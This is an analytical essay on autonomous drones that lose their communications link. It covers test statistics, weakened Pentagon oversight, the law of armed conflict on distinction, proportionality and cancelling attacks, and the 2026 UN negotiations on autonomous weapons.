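Suppose testers fly 300 independent trials without a link, and the weapon never attacks anything it shouldn't. This sounds like strong evidence that it is safe. To find how high the true error rate could still be, let *p* be the chance of a wrongful engagement in each trial. The chance of seeing none in 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

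(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

A weapon that makes a wrongful attack in 1 percent of uses has about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 300 trials without making one. At that rate, it would make about ten wrongful attacks in 1,000 wartime uses. Passing all 300 trials doesn't rule this out, though the real number may be zero.

| Trials with no wrongful engagement | 95 percent upper bound on the rate | Wrongful engagements in 1,000 uses at that rate |
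|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53 percent | 530 |
| 30 | 9.5 percent | 95 |
| 300 | 1 percent | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | 1 |

CODE's final demonstration had four runs, so even four perfect runs would belong in the top row. When no trial has a wrongful engagement, the upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials. One wrongful engagement in 300 trials would raise the bound from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

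In a 2005 report on the Patriot, the Defense Science Board noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in the Iraq campaign, among some 60 Patriot units. With so many encounters, even very rare failures could kill friendly crews.

The upper bound also assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers flew 30 times at each of ten sites, the same trees and parked vehicles may have determined the outcome of every flight at a site. In the worst case, the 300 flights amount to only ten independent trials, and the upper bound is 26 percent. A flight also counts only if the link was down and something was present that the weapon might wrongly attack. If only 20 of the 300 flights met both conditions, the upper bound is 14 percent.

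### Why a range may not represent war

The mix of objects on a test range can make software look far more accurate than it will be in the field. Suppose it recognizes 90 percent of tanks and mistakes 1 percent of other vehicles for tanks. On a range with 50 tanks and 50 other vehicles, it will pick out, on average, 45 tanks and 0.5 other vehicles, so about 99 percent of its picks will be correct. In a district with five tanks and 995 other vehicles, with the same error rates, it will pick out an average of 4.5 tanks and about ten other vehicles, so only about 31 percent of its picks will be correct.

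A developer who reports "99 percent accuracy" should also report the mix of objects in the test. The useful figure for a commander is the number of wrong targets the weapon picks per hour over an area like the one it will search.

A range also tends to have fewer surprises. Testers know where the targets are, and safety rules keep civilians away. Testers also can't freely jam satellite navigation or phone frequencies where aircraft and nearby towns depend on them. Simulation can supply crowds, heavy jamming and thousands of repetitions, but only in forms its designers thought of. The manual therefore calls for both live and simulated tests, and for checks on how faithfully the simulation represents the weapon and its surroundings.

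The enemy will also keep adapting after the test ends. Russian troops had partly learned to counter the Hornet within months of its widespread use, and a completely new jammer or decoy makes old trials less relevant. Testing therefore has to continue after fielding. The manual calls for early detection of data drift, when the data a system meets in use no longer resemble its training data. It also calls for testers to support monitoring that can return a weapon to an earlier version or a safer mode. While the link is down, nobody learns of the drift until data come back some other way.

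Recovering those data is hard because a one-way drone destroys its own recorder. The drone could send a short burst of data just before impact if jamming allows, or another drone could photograph the site afterwards. It would be a mistake to count an attack as correct because nobody complained, since the people best placed to complain may be dead.

### Who checks the tests

The independent test office has lost much of its staff. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes a June report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorized civilian positions from 126 to 30, and by that September the number had recovered to 45. The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly for ordinary reasons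 such as completed tests and canceled programs.

Staff told GAO that they lacked expertise, particularly in electronic warfare, which they need to judge a test under jamming. GAO warned of undocumented weaknesses in fielded weapons but did not confirm any cases.

Outsiders can also check less than before. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), the test office removed its reports from public view, including some that had been online for years. An official said adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from them. That concern is reasonable for details of particular weapons, but it doesn't explain why the public can't see how many trials a weapon had or whether an independent team opposed it.

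A second GAO report, *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, examines selected Pentagon AI projects, including automatic target recognition. From June to August 2025, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main results. Seven officials said the department would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Six said their offices had identified risks in operational use, and four said they had not.

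"Don't know" is a weaker answer than "no", and some of the projects were at an early stage, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story. The guidelines GAO asked about come from a memo and are not binding. But for a weapon that needs senior review, Directive 3000.09 makes monitoring a condition of fielding. If the official in charge of such a weapon still couldn't answer the question at the fielding stage, there would be no basis for approval.

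GAO's survey shows that the gap exists in some projects, but not how common it is. GAO cautions that its ten projects can't represent the whole department, which had counted 378 projects by February 2026. Even if GAO had drawn the ten at random, three uncertain answers would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office that is supposed to help with these guidelines had filled three of its ten positions in February. By April, the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its responsible AI plan. It agreed with GAO's recommendations on staffing and coordination but had not carried them out by October 22.

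### The case for fielding faster

In November 2025, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In January 2026, he argued that the danger of moving too slowly with military AI outweighs the effects of "imperfect alignment".

There is a serious argument against delaying a weapon for long testing. Soldiers who wait for a better weapon have to fight with a worse one, and some die. An ineffective drone also leads to deaths, because its unit must send another or put people at risk to do the same job. If the alternative is unguided artillery, delaying a more precise weapon could harm civilians as well. A two-year test may measure performance against jammers the enemy no longer uses.

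Whether the argument holds for a given weapon depends on the numbers. Suppose a drone would save two soldiers a month, so three more months of testing would lead to six deaths. Suppose also that the tests have an even chance of finding a fault that causes wrongful engagements in 2 percent of attacks. Over 1,000 attacks, the tests would prevent ten wrongful engagements on average (0.5 × 0.02 × 1,000). If each would kill one person, the tests would prevent more deaths than the delay caused. Over 200 attacks, they would prevent only two deaths on average, fewer than the six caused by the delay.

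The case for early fielding also looks stronger if people will notice the fault quickly. If monitoring in the field would reveal it after 100 attacks, testing beforehand prevents only one wrongful engagement on average. But monitoring works worst for a weapon that acts without a link, so this argument is weakest for the weapons that jamming is supposed to justify.

Anyone proposing shorter tests should therefore estimate the losses the weapon would prevent and provide the casualty records behind that estimate. They should also compare the weapon side by side with the one it would replace, counting wrongful engagements by both, and provide evidence that errors in the field will be detected. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI. He has a point, because a trial that finds the software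 attacking decoys improves the weapon as well as protecting bystanders. But testing still delays a weapon that could prevent losses.

The department could avoid much of that cost by fielding the weapon's functions in stages. It could start with a drone that returns home or finishes an attack on a marked target, and add the software that attacks new targets once the tests are complete. While the pilot has a link, the recognition software could run without control over the weapon and record which target it would have chosen. Engineers could compare its choices with the pilot's over thousands of real flights, far more than a test range could provide. Those flights would still underrepresent the places where jamming is worst, so the department would also need trials with the link cut.

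## What human judgment remains when nobody can intervene

A commander who sends a drone into jamming can make many decisions before takeoff but can't change them after the link fails. People disagree about whether those early decisions are enough. American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", while many states and campaign groups want "meaningful human control". Both standards are easy to meet when a pilot approves each target over a working link, but once nobody can intervene, an attack may meet one but not the other.

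### Two standards for human involvement

Supporters of the American standard argue that people can exercise judgment in advance. A commander chooses the weapon, the type of target, the area and the time, using intelligence about who is there and test results that show how the weapon behaves. If those choices are sound, the attack carries out a human decision even though nobody can call it back, as with an artillery shell. Under the standard, "appropriate" judgment may mean approving every target in one mission and only a search area in another, depending on the weapon and the situation.

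This view has some support among governments. According to SIPRI (2023), a Stockholm institute that studies armed conflict, states seem to agree that existing law lets people use autonomous functions to help carry out the judgments it requires. They also seem to agree that this has limits, partly because some rules are addressed specifically to humans and because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Lawyers have argued about those limits since at least November 2012, when Human Rights Watch published its case against autonomous weapons and Schmitt and Thurnher replied in *Out of the Loop*.

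Meaningful human control has no agreed definition. Its supporters usually mean that a person must understand the weapon and the current situation well enough to judge the attack, and must have a real chance to stop it. They would say that someone who made a decision about a road at ten o'clock has not judged whether to attack a car that drives along it at eleven.

The two camps overlap more than their slogans suggest. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to United Nations delegates, Bonnie Docherty said human control and judgment should include a responsible chain of command; limits on targets, time, space and number of engagements; a guarantee that only a human can change the target and mission parameters; and the ability to deactivate or neutralize the weapon. A commander can settle nearly all of this before launch,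 and only deactivation clearly depends on a communications link.

Russia told the same UN process in September 2026 that human control helps ensure that these weapons comply with the law, but that each state should decide what form it takes. Under that approach, a government could endorse human control and still field a weapon that nobody can stop. It is more useful to ask what the responsible person knew at launch and what they left the weapon to decide.

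### Comparing the weapon with a missile

The strongest argument for judgment in advance is that armies have long used weapons they cannot recall. A cruise missile at 800 km/h takes 75 minutes to fly 1,000 km. If its crew cannot redirect it, they are as unable to respond to a change at the target as the commander of a jammed drone. Few people think this alone makes the missile unlawful. A strict rule that someone must always be able to stop an attack would also prohibit ordinary artillery, so anyone who proposes it has to accept that result or explain why a drone is different.

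The difference lies in what people fix at launch.

| | Missile aimed at a building | Missile locked on to a vehicle | Drone that hunts a type of radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object attacked | Fixed | Fixed | Any radar that matches |
| Place | Fixed | Wherever the vehicle goes | Anywhere in the search area |
| Time of impact | Known closely | Known closely | Any time during the search |
| People nearby at impact | Planners can study one place | Planners can study a short stretch of road | Planners must study every place a radar could be |

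People planning an attack on a building can watch it for days and learn when the night shift leaves. The commander of a radar-hunting drone may know the area well but doesn't know which part of it the drone will hit. The missile comparison therefore supports letting a drone finish an attack on a marked tank, but gives little support for letting it choose the tank itself.

A mine is a closer comparison for a weapon that selects its own target. Someone decides where to put the mine and how long it stays active, and then whatever triggers its sensor becomes the target. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes mines set off by their victims as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

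States have never accepted that choosing where and when to lay mines is enough to make them safe. A 1907 Hague convention required certain naval mines to become harmless after their users lost control of them, within one hour for unanchored mines. In 1996, states agreed on rules for landmines that included fencing, monitoring and limits on how long the mines could remain active. A year later, a large majority of states decided that these rules were insufficient for mines set off by a person and banned those mines, while anti-vehicle mines stayed legal.

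A drone with a camera can be far more selective than a pressure plate, which is a fair reason to treat it less strictly. It can also search many square kilometers, while a mine threatens only what comes to it. But in the 1907 rule, states had already dealt with loss of control by requiring the weapon to make itself harmless.

### Distinction

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, has no specific rules for lost links, so commanders have to apply the general rules on attacks. A useful test case is the radar hunter from the discussion of Directive 3000.09, which may attack any radar of a listed model in a marked area for up to an hour after its link drops.

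Under the principle of distinction, forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. The ICRC argues that the person who activates an autonomous weapon must ensure that every possible strike will be lawful across the whole area and period in which the weapon operates, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. It treats the attack as beginning at activation because no human assesses anything after that. It acknowledges that others define the start of an attack differently.

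The radar-hunting weapon is fairly well suited to conditions where nobody can intervene. Lawyers class a military radar as a military objective by nature, so it will almost certainly still be one in an hour. The commander mainly has to check that no civilian radar in the area, such as one at an airport, resembles the models on the weapon's target list.

Many other objects are military only because of how someone is using them. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers to the front and usually stops being one when they get off. Suppose that such trips last half an hour on average and end at random moments. The chance that a bus is still carrying soldiers at time *t* after someone last checked is

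P = e^(−t/30), with *t* in minutes

That gives 85 percent after five minutes, 37 percent after half an hour and 14 percent after an hour. In the earlier example, the drone might confuse the marked truck with another vehicle. Here, the problem would remain even if the drone tracked the right bus perfectly, because the bus's status would have changed. A pilot might see the soldiers leave and break off the attack. The onboard software would have to detect that they had left and also interpret what that meant.

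People's status can change even faster, since a soldier can be wounded or surrender within seconds. The law recognizes no single gesture of surrender. According to the ICRC, some states, including France and Belgium, treat a white flag as surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, treat it as a request to talk. A weapon's sensors may also register much the same movement from a soldier laying down a rifle as from one preparing to fire. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

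Human pilots also misread gestures, especially on a poor video feed, so a fair comparison would count the errors of both pilots and autonomous weapons. An advocate of autonomous attacks on infantry would have to provide that comparison, including cases in which soldiers surrender in unexpected ways.

The principle of distinction also covers how a commander uses an otherwise lawful weapon. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if a commander activates a drone to attack a type of troop carrier where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. The attack is also indiscriminate, in its view, if the commander doesn't know what else might trigger the drone. The ICRC gives no error rate at which a false match becomes "reasonably expected", so commanders and lawyers would still have to agree on one.

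### Proportionality

An attack is disproportionate if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Commanders judge this before the attack, based on what they can reasonably foresee, so they can make the judgment even if they will be unable to intervene later. It is harder to make when the target has not been chosen in advance.

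Suppose a radar could be at any of ten places, all equally likely. Nine are empty fields, and the tenth is beside a clinic, where an attack would probably kill 30 people. The expected toll is therefore three deaths. The law sets no number, but suppose the commander judges that destroying this radar could justify at most five civilian deaths. The expected toll is within that limit, but if the radar is beside the clinic, the drone will probably kill six times as many civilians as the commander thought acceptable.

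A commander who followed the ICRC's approach would assess each possible strike, not the average, so would have to exclude the clinic from the search area. A pilot with a link could search all ten places and decline to attack at the clinic. Losing the link is therefore a military disadvantage even under a permissive reading of the law, because the commander must give up some lawful targets in advance to avoid an unlawful one.

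The military advantage of a strike can also disappear. The ICRC accepts that when several drones attack radars to open a path for an air raid, the commander may weigh each strike as part of the larger operation. Suppose the raid is canceled because of bad weather twenty minutes after the drones lose their links. They keep searching, and one destroys a radar next to a block of flats. The commander had accepted the risk to civilians there to protect aircraft that never took off. Setting the drones to stop searching when the raid is due to end would limit this problem but would not help if the raid is canceled early.

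### Precautions and the choice of weapon

Attackers must also take all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians, or at least to minimize the harm. They must verify targets, choose suitable weapons and tactics, and give warnings when circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, given both military and humanitarian considerations.

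This rule makes the alternatives to autonomy a legal question as well as a technical one. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse an attacker from a precaution that another weapon would have allowed. If a fiber-optic drone could reach the same truck and let a person watch it until impact, the attacker may have to use that drone. If both available weapons are autonomous, the attacker may have to choose the one a person can stop quickly.

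A commander may reasonably object that the cable drones have run out or that resupplying them would mean driving under fire, since both are relevant military considerations. It would be much harder to excuse a military that had years to buy cable, relays or better radios and bought none because its autonomous drones made them unnecessary. The law is unclear on how far back such choices count, but an attacker shouldn't be able to make a precaution infeasible by choosing not to prepare for it.

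The same rule can favor autonomy. If the only other available weapon is unguided artillery, and trials show that the drone would harm fewer civilians, the commander may have to use the drone. Either way, the commander needs evidence about the weapons actually available.

Onboard safeguards such as a timer that disarms the warhead are useful, but in the ICRC's view they do not satisfy the duty by themselves. Someone still has to decide whether the timer's setting suits the place.

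### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Link loss most directly affects attackers' duty to make every feasible effort to cancel or suspend an attack once they can see that its target isn't military or that it would do excessive harm to civilians. The duty appears in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty the United States has not ratified, but the ICRC regards the duty as customary law, which binds every state.

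The duty to stop an attack applies only if the problem becomes apparent and stopping is feasible. When an artillery shell is in the air, both conditions may be unmet, and the gunners do not break the law merely because they cannot stop it. On this reading, a commander who has lost contact with a drone has not breached the duty either.

Supporters of meaningful human control answer that the duty would be worth little if an attacker could avoid it by choosing a weapon that nobody can stop. The ICRC makes the related argument that, because the duty continues during the attack, instructions given beforehand cannot be sufficient precautions by themselves. It wants designers to let users monitor a weapon and deactivate it in time. But it also provides for weapons that don't allow this, and would require them to destroy or neutralize themselves. So even the ICRC does not treat the inability to cancel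 an attack as unlawful in every case.

The better view is that losing the ability to cancel an attack doesn't by itself breach the duty. But the commander then has to know more beforehand, and the decision to give up that ability is subject to the rule on precautions. If a practical alternative would have let a person stop the attack, the attacker needs a good reason for rejecting it.

How much more the commander must know depends on the time without a link. Suppose that in a certain area something happens once every five hours, on average, that would make a reasonable person call off the attack, such as a family arriving at a house near the target. If these events occur at random, the chance of at least one during the outage is

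P = 1 − e^(−t/H)

where *t* is the time without a link and *H* is the average time between events.

| Time without a link | Chance that a reason to cancel arises |
|---|---|
| 11 seconds | 0.06 percent |
| 86 seconds | 0.5 percent |
| 20 minutes | 6 percent |
| 1 hour | 18 percent |

An hour's search would be as safe in this respect as an 86-second final approach only if such events happened in the search area no more than about once every nine days. Some deserts and stretches of sea may meet that standard, but a road with traffic will not. A commander who claims that such a road does should have many days of observation as evidence.

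Whether an attack can be cancelled also depends on why the link is down. Cancellation may be impossible when an enemy jams every channel, but a force that has ordered radio silence can still send an abort order, at the risk of revealing the transmitter. If the staff learn that a drone is heading for a shelter full of civilians, they have to weigh that risk against those lives, and may be obliged to transmit. The same applies when a force's own jammer blocks its drones, because the force may be able to switch the jammer off for a few seconds. A force that plans to operate in silence should therefore give its drones a receiver that stays on, set a short abort code, and keep watching the target by other means so that someone knows when to send the code.

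### Responsibility after the link fails

A machine cannot stand trial, so responsibility has to rest with people and states. The *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), includes the principle that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines. This principle rules out blaming the machine but doesn't identify which person is responsible.

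Several people shape what a jammed weapon does. An engineer programs how it behaves when it loses its communications link, an official approves that behavior, a technician loads the target list, and a commander chooses where and when to launch. If the technician loads the wrong list, the commander may have had no way to know. The engineer's work can do little to protect refugees if the commander orders a search for trucks on a road full of them.

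Lawyers often turn to command responsibility, under which a superior can be guilty because of crimes committed by subordinates. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) examine the doctrine's elements in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, including a superior-subordinate relationship, whether the superior knew or should have known, the duty to prevent or punish, and causation. The doctrine fits a general whose officers recklessly launch drones into a town, but it fits less well when the commander launches the drone personally, because a drone isn't a subordinate who can commit a crime. It is simpler then to judge the launch as the commander's own act.

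A commander who expects the link to fail is in a more demanding position. If they had reasonably expected to supervise the drone, they could say that the loss of contact was an accident and point to the fallback behavior they had chosen. But a commander who launched the drone because it could work without a link cannot claim that the loss of supervision was unexpected, and launch is their last opportunity to exclude the clinic or shorten the search.

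A wrongful attack that a headquarters could foresee almost with certainty may still be nobody's crime. In the earlier testing example, a weapon that attacked the wrong thing in 1 percent of uses had about a 95 percent chance of doing so at least once in 300 uses. A commander who launches one such weapon will probably avoid the error, but a headquarters that approves 300 launches should expect it, without knowing which launch it will be. Each commander may have acted reasonably, and war crimes generally require more than an honest mistake. The state is still responsible for what its armed forces do, and the officials who accepted the error rate should have to defend that decision.

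The enemy's jamming does not transfer this responsibility. Jamming an incoming weapon is normally a lawful defense, and the ICRC would require users to understand how their weapon reacts to electronic countermeasures and deception. A military that cited expected jamming as a reason to buy the weapon also foresaw the jamming.

If a jammer crew feeds a drone false positions to steer it into an apartment building, the crew has helped direct the attack and may share responsibility for it. The attacker could be blameless if the enemy used a new technique that no reasonable tester would have anticipated. But under Additional Protocol I, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties toward civilians. If the enemy puts a decoy radar next to a school, it has endangered the children, but the attacker still has to take precautions against decoys.

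Investigators will have trouble applying any of this if the drone has destroyed its own recorder. Before launch, the commander should therefore record what they expect to happen to the link, when someone last observed the area, which alternatives are available and what limits the drone has. In their draft, the UN experts called for effective internal investigations of possible violations, which would be difficult without such records.

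### What the Red Cross would permit

The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits two groups of autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. The treaty would ban weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, which the ICRC thinks are likely to include some machine-learning weapons and some swarms. It would also ban autonomous weapons that target people.

All other autonomous weapons could attack only targets that are military objectives by nature, in places without civilians or civilian objects. The treaty would also limit the duration, area and number of engagements. People would have to be able to supervise and deactivate the weapon "to the maximum extent feasible", and if that was not feasible, the weapon would need an effective way to destroy or neutralize itself.

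This last provision is important for jamming, because it means that the ICRC does not demand a permanent link.

| Drone without a link | Likely result under the ICRC's proposals |
|---|---|
| Follows a tank that its pilot marked | Not covered, because a person selected the target |
| Hunts air defense radars in an empty area for 20 minutes, then disarms | Could be permitted if its behavior is predictable |
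| Hunts trucks on a highway | Prohibited, because trucks are not military by nature and civilians use the road |
| Hunts infantry | Prohibited |

The obvious military objection to the ICRC's limits is that armies move much of their fuel and ammunition in ordinary trucks. A country fighting an invasion would give up valuable targets if its jammed drones could attack only tanks, radars and similar equipment. The limits would still allow pilots to attack trucks using a cable or a satellite link, as Ukrainian pilots do, so the country would give up only the trucks that no pilot can reach, though that loss could be considerable.

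The phrase "maximum extent feasible" is also open to abuse. A military that saved money on radios could claim that supervision was not feasible. A treaty would need to define feasibility by what communications equipment the military could reasonably have fitted to the weapon, as well as by the conditions when it was used.

### The UN talks in 2026

The main international negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that regulates weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus, so one country can block a new rule.

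A group of government experts worked on a set of elements for a possible instrument from 2024 to 2026 and adopted its report on September 4, 2026. According to its chair, in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the elements require human judgment and control to ensure compliance with the law. They also cover testing and other measures during a weapon's life, and responsibility for its use. He said the group agreed on them without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced important deletions and other changes at the last minute. Another United Nations transcript records that Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations.

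Under the experts' draft of December 2025, states should ensure that these weapons can be deactivated in time "and/or" can destroy, deactivate or neutralize themselves. A jammed drone that disarms after twenty minutes would satisfy that wording even if no one could reach it before then. Delegations have since revised the text, so the December wording is evidence of their thinking rather than the agreed rule.

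The same draft would prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. That seems to rule out a drone that widens its search when it finds nothing. The rule is less clear for a drone that needs approval to attack while its link works but may attack anything on a list once jamming begins. The manufacturer could argue that a person wrote both sets of rules in advance, so the drone did not change its own parameters. A future instrument should specify whether losing a link may ever widen a weapon's authority to attack.

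The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) accepted the experts' draft report of July 2026 as a strong enough basis for negotiations but identified two serious omissions. The draft did not ban targeting people, and delegates had removed an earlier provision restricting targets to military objectives by nature. These two limits do the most to make advance judgment reliable when a communications link may fail, because they confine the weapon to targets whose status seldom changes.

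The convention's Review Conference in November then had to decide what to do with the experts' work. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, a Khaama Press article relaying Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

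The conference ended early on November 21 with a compromise that gives experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one and noted that 163 states had backed such negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October.

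Until at least 2028, commanders will probably have to rely on the general law of armed conflict, earlier weapons treaties and national policy. The consensus on human judgment and control is a diplomatic advance, but commanders will not be able to use it to determine how long a jammed drone may search.

### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

American military thinking may be moving toward less human involvement. In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official guidance on how the armed forces decide what to attack. It did not publish the revision, but Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. In a new chapter on the future, the Pentagon warns that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

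A Pentagon official responded that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies do not select or strike targets autonomously. This response and the doctrine can both be true, because the doctrine describes what the military may need in the future and the official was describing the present. "Critical operational decisions" could also mean the decision to launch a weapon but not the choice of each target, so the official's phrase does not establish whether a person would approve a target after a link failed.

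The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI. It refers to serious moral and legal dilemmas and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. In June, the president separately ordered an update of Directive 3000.09, the policy that would normally contain such guidelines.

The reported reasons for complete autonomy are speed and adversaries' AI. Jamming is not among them, so the doctrine is weak evidence that communications denial requires autonomous weapons.

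The doctrine's nearer-term vision is of systems in which AI starts actions "with human monitoring". In some respects, that arrangement depends on communications more than the present one, in which a human has to start each action and a lost link therefore stops the next attack. If AI starts the actions, the attacks can continue after a lost link removes the human. Before adopting such a system, the Pentagon would need to decide whether it stops when human monitoring is lost.
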